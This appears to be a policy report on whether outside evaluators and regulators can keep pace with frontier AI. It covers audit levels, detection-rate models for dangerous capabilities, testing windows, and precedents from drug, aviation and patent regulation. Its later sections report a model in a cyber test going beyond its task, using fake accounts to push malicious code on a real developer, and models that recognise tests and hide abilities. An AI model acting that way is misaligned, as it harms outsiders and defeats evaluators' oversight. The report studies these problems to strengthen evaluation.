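Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that evaluate AI models, propose auditing whole companies as well as individual models. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
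| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the model's workings; internal records; interviews with staff | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
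| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams; surprise inspections; checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 audits for every frontier developer, and level 2 audits soon for the leading ones. Only level 1 was feasible in January 2026. They expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of that year, and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 if companies and governments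 invested heavily.

The cheapest audits therefore rely most on what the company tells the auditor. A level 1 auditor might report only that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a finding can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and every important change adds to the screening work.

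Auditors are also in short supply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Demand is rising, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If rules require more audits than competent people can perform, auditors may rush them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone to measure audit capacity and its growth, so that lawmakers can set requirements that auditors can meet.

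Independence rules make the shortage worse. Many experts own shares in frontier companies or recently worked for them. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its income. An auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay within the 15% limit, and at least ten to stay within the 10% limit. There may not be that many potential clients in frontier AI, so an auditor would have to find clients in other fields or the rules would have to allow more dependence.

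Auditors may also turn down the most dangerous models, because one lawsuit could cost far more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who test in good faith and follow accepted standards, as long as someone remains liable for any harm. They also propose training university researchers to take part in audits and creating an accreditation system. Both would take time, and new auditors need experienced ones to learn from.

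### Software that does part of the review

Dave and colleagues, who work at two American national laboratories, propose automating much of the exchange between regulators and applicants. NRC reviewers send applicants formal requests for explanation, and one round typically takes 60 to 90 days. The reactor company NuScale received more than 4,000 questions about one design and spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application.

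Under the proposal, an AI agent working for the regulator sends its questions directly to one working for the applicant.

1. Each side keeps its own files private, and its agent discloses only what it puts in a message.
2. A neutral computer system records every message permanently, with the sender's digital signature.
3. An agent must trace any binding technical claim to a source, since "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination". If it can't, a person has to write the answer.
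4. The agents settle simple questions between themselves, but a named person must sign anything with legal force, such as a formal request or an application.

Dave and colleagues tried this in a mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium purification system. The agents settled two rounds of questions about the software's false alarms and detection times in under two minutes. In another exchange, the applicant's agent said that the formal test reports were unfinished and that the preliminary results lacked an independent quality review. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal request and waited for a human reviewer to approve it.

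Dave and colleagues estimate savings of $89 million for a full reactor review, assuming 4,000 questions at an average of 89 hours each and $250 an hour.

| Method | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | $89 million | 42 months |
| Each side uses AI, but people handle the exchange | $54 million to $74 million | 21 months |
| The two sides' agents exchange messages directly | $21 million to $44 million | 15 months |

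These projections depend on the researchers' own estimates of how much labour direct exchange would replace, which range from 70% to 98% for routine questions and from 40% to 65% for entirely new kinds of problem. The questions account for only 356,000 hours, less than a fifth of what NuScale reported for its whole application. Cutting those hours by 77% would save about 14% of NuScale's total.

Dave and colleagues also analysed 1,236 documents from reactor reviews and found that 95% had no "blocking issue", meaning that nobody was waiting for something like guidance from the NRC or data from a supplier. They treat these documents as the opportunity for automation, but the questions in them could still have required difficult engineering. The projected savings in time and money also don't show whether the software would notice the same safety problems as a human reviewer.

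### When evidence is cheaper to produce than to check

AI also makes it cheaper to produce the things that evaluators must check, including test reports. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models what happens when output grows but the supply of human checkers stays fixed. Let *V*, *L* and *C* again be volume, work per item and capacity, with only human work counted, and let *m* be the share of checking that machines can do at any volume. The share checked is

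min{1, *m* + (1 − *m*) × *C*/(*V* × *L*)}.

In Gan's example, machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles, people have time for a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. After another doubling, it is 30%.

Better software can make up the difference. Suppose each check a machine does is one fewer for human reviewers. To keep the share at 60%, machines would have to do 40% of the checking after the first doubling and 50% after the second. If machines could do all of it, volume would no longer matter. The crucial question is therefore how much of a safety review a machine can do reliably. The formula doesn't show this, or how many unchecked outputs are dangerous.

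Gan studies the machine-learning conference ICLR, where both output and checking are visible. Organizers have kept the number of reviews at about four per paper since 2021, even as submissions grew. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in their judgments. This looks like the weaker scrutiny expected from overloaded reviewers, although other changes at the conference could also explain it.

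Automation may also reduce the future supply of evaluators. If people learn to judge work by first doing it, automating junior jobs removes their training. Suppose the number of trainees halves and 3.3% of experienced evaluators leave each year, a rate Gan uses for illustration. The number of experienced evaluators stays the same until the missing trainees would have qualified, then falls by about 14% over the next ten years. Gan notes that nobody has yet tested this prediction.

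Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask which work people can afford to verify at all. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the price of an expert's time, *t* is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge, and *S* is the expert's experience. Suppose that an expert costs $1,000 a day and has an experience score of 10. Verifying a result that proves right or wrong within five days costs $500, while one that takes 500 days costs $50,000. If the verification budget is $10,000, nobody will verify the slower result, however cheap it was to produce. More experienced experts work faster, but they may charge so much more that verification becomes no cheaper.

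The formula counts the whole waiting time as a burden because the expert remains responsible until the truth is known. This probably overstates the burden on a regulator that can restrict and monitor a product while waiting. But it helps explain why some safety claims are easier to delegate than others. A tester can show within minutes that a model has broken into a computer, but it may take years to disprove a claim that the model will never deceive its users.

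Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. If two automated checkers each miss 10% of dangers and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if half of each checker's misses come from a shared weakness, together they miss about 5%. A regulator that assumed independence would then underestimate the number of missed dangers by a factor of about five.

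### Aircraft certification before the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues, the FAA had come to delegate so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts.

The Boeing employees who represented the FAA still answered to Boeing's managers. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. When technical experts objected, managers often overruled them to protect the schedule. The FAA was also poorly equipped to notice these problems. Hadfield and Clark write that before the crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the FAA's oversight was underfunded and inadequate. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification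 of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

The 96% figure is a share of parts and doesn't measure danger, and the few parts a regulator checks itself could include the most important ones. Commercial flying in rich countries also built up an exceptional safety record under a system that relied heavily on manufacturers, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The surveys and the inspectors' reports are stronger evidence, because they show that the people doing the checks were under pressure and that the agency supervising them had too little money.

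### What independence, audits of auditors and liability can repair

Supporters of private auditing can reply that Boeing's checkers were Boeing's employees. An outside auditor doesn't depend on the developer's managers for promotion but may depend on them for its next contract. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was formally independent of the energy company Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen audited work that it had helped to design, and Enron collapsed in a scandal.

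Changing who pays would address this more directly. At levels 3 and 4 of the scheme by Brundage and colleagues, the money would have to come from a source other than the audited company, which could be an industry levy, a fund run by the regulator, or insurers. Insurers want accurate estimates of danger because they pay for the damage, but this applies only to damage their policies cover, and some have begun to exclude harm from AI. Evidence on how well these arrangements work is scarce, so Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of them.

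Governments can also audit the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Such a body could repeat some audits with the same access the auditor had and compare the results. Suppose a lenient audit brings an auditor $500,000 of extra business, while losing its licence would cost $10 million. If repeat audits always exposed leniency, repeating slightly more than one audit in 20 would make leniency unprofitable. If they exposed it only half the time, the body would have to repeat more than one in ten. Either way, it would need far fewer evaluators than a government that tested every product itself.

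This works only if the auditor believes it could lose its licence. In a field of a few hundred people, closing a large auditor might leave several developers with nobody to test their models, so officials might hesitate to do it. A larger supply of auditors would make each one easier to discipline. Inspection doesn't guarantee careful work either, since the accounting board has repeatedly criticized auditors for neglecting details and merely ticking boxes.

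Liability gives auditors another reason to be careful. Hadfield and Clark point out that the credit rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis were shielded by law from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. But an auditor that earns $500,000 from a job can't pay for a disaster. It can be held liable for its own negligence, and the developer, which has more money and controls the product, for the harm. Some harm could exceed what even the developer could pay, so the government still needs the power to block a release and evaluators who know when to use it.

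## Whether tests can keep up with rising AI capabilities

Evaluators can block a dangerous AI model only if their tests show that it is dangerous. As models improve, old tests become too easy to reveal the full capabilities of new ones, and evaluators need harder tests. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when test development falls behind.

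### How the detection model works

The detection model places all dangerous abilities on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples. Nobody can directly observe an AI model's true level, *Y*, so evaluators run tests at many levels and estimate it as the highest level at which a test has detected danger. This estimate is a lower bound on *Y*.

Test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which the tests detect an ability at level *y*. Within a narrow band of levels of width d*y*, they detect it with probability *r*(*y*)d*y*, provided that the AI model has the ability. Tests above *Y* always fail. The estimate therefore stays at or below a level *y* only if every test between *y* and *Y* fails. Multiplying the chances of failure across all the narrow bands gives the distribution of the estimate:

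*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *Y*.

The average underestimate is the integral of *F* from 0 to *Y*. If *h* is a threshold above which a government considers AI models too dangerous, the chance of noticing that one has crossed it is

1 − *F*(*h*) = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *h* to *Y*.

If sensitivity has the same value *k* at every level, the average underestimate is (1 − exp(−*kY*))/*k*, which soon settles at about 1/*k*.

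Suppose sensitivity is 2 up to level 5 and evaluators have no tests above that level. The government sets its threshold at level 4.

| True level | Average estimate | Average underestimate | Chance of noticing that the threshold was crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 86% |

Above level 5, further progress does not change the test results. A regulator that looked only at test scores would think the danger had stopped growing when it had not. If the threshold were at level 5 or higher, evaluators would never notice when AI capabilities crossed it.

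Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, with the threshold at level 5. When the tests cover the whole scale, even the less sensitive set misses the crossing less than 10% of the time. When sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, the more sensitive set misses it about 10% of the time and the less sensitive set about 40%. If the government then raises its threshold past the point where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, so even the more sensitive tests are of little use there.

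Evaluators also have to decide which level of capability new tests should target. If they build all of them just above their latest estimate of AI capabilities, they will aim too low, because that estimate is itself too low, and the error grows over time. If they build all of them around the threshold, they get no warning that AI models are approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They also warn against starting late, since evaluators would have to build more tests in less time and would know less about how quickly the danger was rising.

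### Why delay costs more when progress is fast

Suppose that capability rises by *v* levels a month and that *d* months pass between a test and a decision based on it. If good tests exist above the threshold and evaluators run them continuously, AI models will on average have passed the threshold by about

1/*k* + *v* × *d*

levels when somebody acts. With a sensitivity of 2 and a delay of two months, this is one level if capability rises by a quarter of a level a month, and 2.5 levels if it rises by a full level a month.

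Halving the delay would save a quarter of a level at the slower pace and a full level at the faster one. Doubling the sensitivity would save a quarter of a level at either pace. When progress is fast, evaluators may therefore gain more by reporting sooner than by making their tests more sensitive.

The time needed to build tests has a similar effect. If a new test takes four months to build and capability rises by half a level a month, evaluators must start building tests for models two levels above today's best. If capability rises twice as fast, they must aim four levels ahead, where it is harder to guess what a dangerous ability would look like.

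Evaluators may also build tests too slowly. Suppose tests and capability both start at level 5, and each month capability rises by half a level while evaluators extend their tests by a quarter of a level. After six months, capability is at level 8 and the tests are at level 6.5. With a sensitivity of 2, the average underestimate of capability has grown from 0.5 to 2 levels.

### What the detection model leaves out

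A single scale can't represent dangerous combinations of abilities. An AI model that plans well and deceives well may be more dangerous than evaluators would predict from its score on either ability, much as two drugs that are safe alone can be harmful together. Danger may also stay low for a long time as general ability rises, then increase suddenly.

The detection model also leaves out false alarms. If evaluators run 100 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Because the estimate is the highest level detected, a single false alarm can push it far too high. Evaluators would then need time to check surprising results, and running more tests would add to that work.

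The formula also leaves out AI models that conceal their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, although Bova and colleagues discuss this problem. The researchers found it too hard to infer the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organizations that test frontier models. The value of *k* for today's tests is therefore unknown, so the formula can show how errors grow but not how large they are now.

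### How long evaluators get with a model

Developers often give outside evaluators little time before a release. Bova and colleagues attribute this to competition, because a developer that expects a rival to release a model soon has a reason to keep testing short and predictable. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it had far fewer resources than its example protocol recommended. METR expected its results to underestimate the model's capabilities, partly because it had little time to improve the software that helps the model carry out tasks.

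A simple calculation shows why a window of about 20 business days might be reasonable. Bova and colleagues suggest that sensitivity could rise in proportion to the resources spent on testing. Suppose each day of access adds 0.1 to sensitivity, the tests cover every level, and the AI model is at level 8.

| Access window | Sensitivity | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 business days | 0.5 | 2.0 levels |
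| 10 business days | 1 | 1.0 level |
| 20 business days | 2 | 0.5 levels |
| 40 business days | 4 | 0.25 levels |

Extending the window from one week to four improves the estimate by 1.5 levels. Another four weeks improve it by only a quarter of a level and double users' wait for the product. The case for a short window is even weaker if evaluators need most of the first week to set up their tests.

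The 20-day figure depends on the invented rate of 0.1 a day. If evaluators learn half as quickly, they are still one level too low after 20 days, and a longer window may be worth the delay. The developer also needs time to fix whatever the evaluators find, so even a long window may end too late if it ends on the day of release.

In Britain, no law guarantees evaluators time to test models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But AISI can't compel a company to share a model, so its access depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this access has been under threat.

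### New models and the time it takes to build tests

An outside review can take longer than the gap between two releases. On March 12, 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview 26 days later and released Claude Fable 5 nine weeks after that. Anthropic's next major risk report, from August, covered the models the company had on July 15. METR's reviews of two parts of that report appeared on October 20 and November 5, about 14 and 16 weeks after July 15.

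Part of that time went into writing the report, so these intervals don't show how quickly METR can work. A review finished after a model is in use can't inform the decision to release it, though it can help with the next model if the two are similar.

Harder tests also take longer to build. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark it created with Epoch AI in which AI agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents can already complete tasks that would take people weeks. Evaluators often measure a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need for it. Having three people each try 30 one-day tasks takes 90 days of work. If each task takes three weeks, the total is 270 weeks, or more than five years of one person's time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are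 improving rapidly* that the abilities that could speed up AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Tests can become less informative even if models don't improve, because developers adjust their models to score well on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with six AI companies that revise their plans every month. The simulation starts with four benchmarks and adds nine over 40 months. The companies gradually learn what each benchmark rewards, and can then raise their scores without a matching benefit to users.

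In the simulation, keeping the test questions and their weighting secret narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers chose the schedule of new benchmarks, so it is not evidence of how long real tests take to build. The simulation also modeled user satisfaction rather than danger. Still, it suggests that evaluators must keep replacing their tests if they want them to stay informative, and that secrecy can only partly substitute for doing so.

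### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in normal use, for example by hiding an ability or behaving better. How much this harms testing depends on how consistently it happens.

Suppose an AI model has a 75% chance of hiding an ability in each test, independently of the others. Sensitivity falls from 2 to 0.5, and evaluators can restore it by running four times as many tests. But if there is instead a 30% chance that the model hides the ability in every test, evaluators will miss it at least 30% of the time, however many tests they run.

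In its main disagreement with Anthropic's February report, METR doubted that Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment was sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised the tests. Anthropic lists the same concern as a limitation in its August report, *Risk Report* (2026), and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows how difficult test results can be to interpret. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*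 (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either training had improved or the newer models had become better at recognising tests. Either change would produce good test results, but only better training would make the models safer in use. Evaluators could try to tell the two apart by making some tests look more realistic and checking whether the models behave worse in them.

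But realistic tests can put outsiders at risk. AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, AISI restricted that access, which protects outsiders but may make it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested.

Developers also have a reason to explain away bad results. Bova and colleagues list this as a barrier to good testing, because a company facing a deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false alarm. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a criticism that Anthropic did something similar. The company told Congress that incidents in which its models hacked strangers were best explained by a faulty set-up, not by the models' goals, and later backed away from this statement. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better.

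### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report covers three dangers: misaligned models that act against people's interests, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the first. The section it reviews mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

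Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it has missed. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if it were wrong.

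Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

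A hypothetical example shows why the last doubt matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and 95% of safe models pass an alignment assessment. If the assessment catches 80% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If it catches only 20%, a pass looks just as reassuring but lowers the chance to just under 9%.

Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason for confidence as models improve. Evaluators who rely on it need an upper bound on what a model can do. The detection model's estimate is only a lower bound, and Bova and colleagues leave upper bounds to later work. If tests underestimate capability by a growing amount, the argument from limited capability will still seem sound for some time after it no longer is.

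METR's reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Their agreement that risk was low therefore depends heavily on information Anthropic chose to provide. Their criticism is easier to trust, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its review of the section on automated AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, anyone relying on the threshold for an early warning would have received it months late.

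### What more staff and time would cure

Some of these problems come from doing too little testing. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in 9 of 43 runs, evaluators who have time for only five runs have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 20 runs, the chance falls below 1%. With more people and longer access, evaluators could also build harder tests, measure how long people take on them, check false alarms and review a developer's evidence more thoroughly.

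Running tests safely takes staff too. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the Mythos 5 incident and assigned several teams to improve security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The teams restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how to design them. AISI resumed most of its testing around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). More engineers might have shortened the pause, which lasted about eight weeks if it began with the incident report on August 4. That is almost as long as the gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.

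Extra staff can't force a developer to hand over a model or to let evaluators publish what they find. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private evidence and could freely publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, particularly if the aim is to slow a race, but the removal leaves outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning. Giving a government evaluator a legal right of access would help, as would letting a second evaluator see the same evidence.

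Longer testing windows before release also do little about dangers that arise earlier. AISI's guidance *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. A company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it to the public. AISI wants to work with developers on better practices but does not seek to make them compulsory. In its June report, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at release. Such assessments could cover internal use, but only if the company lets evaluators examine it.

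The hardest problem is that nobody yet knows how to test for some of the dangers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Even with extensive access, METR found that much of the evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure. More researchers could help develop better methods, but a government that hires them can't predict when, or whether, they will find a way to detect deceptive behaviour in a model, even if it can estimate how many more existing tests they will run.

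## What drug, patent, chemical and nuclear regulators did when applications outran staff

Drug, patent, chemical and nuclear regulators have all had more work than they could finish promptly. An agency in that position can let applicants wait, examine fewer products, examine them less thoroughly or find more money. Which of these the regulators did depended largely on what legally happened to an application that reviewers had not finished in time.

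### A regulator that learns while it reviews

Regulators can be slow to finish a review even when they aren't overloaded. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a drug regulator that learns about a product during the review and chooses when to stop. Approval is hard to reverse because the agency's reputation has already suffered by the time it recalls a harmful drug. Waiting gives the agency more information, but patients and companies press for a decision.

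Suppose a drug harms people at an unknown rate *μ*. The regulator's first guess has a variance of *s*, which measures how unsure it is. By month *t* of the review, the harm it has observed is

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*),

where *z*(*t*) is random noise with variance *t*, and a larger *σ* means that the evidence is harder to read. The regulator's remaining uncertainty about *μ* is then

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²).

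If *s* is 4 and *σ*² is 12, the uncertainty falls to 2 after three months, to 1 after nine and to 0.5 after 21. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so each extra month of review is less useful than the last.

The regulator approves the drug once its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold. With complete information, the threshold would be *δA*, where *A* is the regulator's gain from approving the drug and *δ* is the rate at which it discounts the future. With incomplete information, the threshold is lower by the value of waiting for more evidence. Suppose *δA* is 5 and the value of waiting is 2 in the second month and 0.5 in the twelfth. A drug with an estimated danger of 4 has to wait in the second month, when the threshold is 3. If the estimate is still 4 in the twelfth, the regulator approves the drug because the threshold has risen to 4.5.

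Very quick approvals are therefore rare in the model, and some drugs are never approved even though the regulator never formally rejects anything. Political pressure shortens reviews by raising *A*, as it did for AIDS drugs in the 1980s and early 1990s. Patients with no treatment push hardest for approval, so the first drug for a disease tends to get the fastest review.

Companies that have submitted many drugs also get faster decisions, because the regulator starts out less uncertain about them. This can be true even if their safety record is somewhat worse than average. Carpenter's main point is that large, established firms can do better without improperly influencing the agency. Small firms wait longer and are less able to survive the wait.

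The model has no variable for staff, but an agency with too few reviewers would presumably learn more slowly. If it learned half as fast, its uncertainty would take six months instead of three to fall to 2. But each month of waiting would teach it less, so it would have less reason to wait. A shortage could therefore lead to longer reviews or to hastier approvals. Staff turnover worsens the problem because officials who leave take their knowledge of particular firms and products with them.

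### User fees and the review clock

When applications outran staff at the FDA, the first effect was longer reviews. The 180-day limit set in 1962 evidently had little force, since the average review took 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News's *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress…*.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a bargain between the FDA, Congress, drug companies and patients' groups, companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would decide faster. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, report that the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The FDA approved about 30 new drugs a year throughout, so the centre came to have far more staff for each approved drug, although many of them did other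 work. The average review had fallen to 19 months by 2001.

In return for the money, the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which offered a significant improvement or treated a disease with no satisfactory therapy, and 12 months for standard drugs. Congress cut the standard deadline to ten months when it reauthorized the programme in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff. But once a review had missed its deadline, the drug could no longer count towards the target, so the FDA had less reason to hurry.

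*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) adds such a deadline to the learning model as a bonus for deciding on time. The bonus speeds up decisions but also leads the regulator to approve more products it should not have approved. In the example above, the regulator in the twelfth month accepts an estimated danger of up to 4.5. A bonus worth 1 on the same scale raises this limit to 5.5. The regulator would then approve some drugs with an estimated danger above 5, where approval would do more harm than good even with complete information.

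Carpenter and Grimmer find that errors often increase exponentially with the size of the bonus, and that deadlines can make review times less predictable even as they shorten the average. A legislature that sets a deadline may therefore have little idea how many extra errors the deadline will cause.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether this happened at the FDA. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved.

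Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before 1992, the rate in the sixth month had been unusually low. Approvals of standard drugs clustered in the twelfth month at first, then in the tenth after the deadline moved from twelve months to ten. That shift is strong evidence that the deadline affected the timing of approvals, since nothing about the drugs themselves would have made the tenth month special.

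The researchers then checked whether drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems after approval than drugs approved earlier or later. They looked at 337 drugs, all subject to the deadlines, and accounted for the year, the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's experience.

| Event after approval | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs |
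|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most prominent | 3.27 times |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times |
| Withdrawal of a particular dosage form, for any reason | 1.54 times (not statistically significant) |

Drugs approved just before a deadline also had more safety alerts. The odds ratio for leaving the market for safety reasons was 6.92. If, hypothetically, 2% of other drugs later left the market for those reasons, about 12% of drugs approved just before a deadline would.

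Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush may have cut short the last stage of review, when officials finalize a drug's label and decide how to manage its risks. If so, some of the harm came from inadequate warnings about drugs that the FDA would have approved anyway. An agency could reduce this harm without lengthening the review by finalizing the warnings earlier.

FDA officials had already disputed an earlier version of this research, which Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli similarly challenged the 2012 study, arguing that it contained clear data errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected the data and added plausible controls, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

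Differences in the difficulty of applications could bias such a study. Reviewers may approve simple drugs early and need all the available time for drugs with worrying results, which would then have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. This explanation is incomplete, since the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which took longer still. Withdrawals are also rare. If 3% of the 337 drugs left the market, that would be only about ten drugs, and reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

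Evidence from outside the user-fee system makes harmful rushing more plausible. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. In a summary of the research, Cohen and colleagues report that 18.64% of approvals in data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

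These approvals were followed by significantly more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially for the drugs regulators had rushed most. No law penalized the regulators for missing these dates. They seem to have been trying to meet their own production targets, so abolishing formal deadlines would probably not end the rush.

The deadlines therefore had a well-established effect on timing and a plausible effect on safety, though the size of the safety effect is uncertain. Neither result shows that the 1992 law did more harm than good. The average review became 14 months shorter, and getting an effective drug to patients that much sooner could save many more lives than are lost to a few additional drugs that are later withdrawn. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have brought a net benefit, and note that the FDA began to adhere less strictly to the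 targets in the spring of 2008.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, rather than whether it is dangerous. Their work is still useful evidence about screening, because they review hundreds of thousands of applications a year and the time allowed for each one varies in a known way.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reports that its backlog of unexamined applications rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025. The average wait for an examiner's first decision rose from 14.8 to 20.5 months. According to Sughrue's *USPTO Update Eleven Months into the New Administration* (2025), the office then moved examiners off other duties and limited the credit they could earn for interviewing applicants to one hour per round of examination. The limit freed time for written decisions but gave examiners less reason to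 talk to applicants, who knew their inventions best.

| Date | Unexamined applications |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 576,103 |
| End of fiscal year 2024 | 793,824 |
| January 2025 | 837,928 |
| End of fiscal year 2025 | 788,229 |
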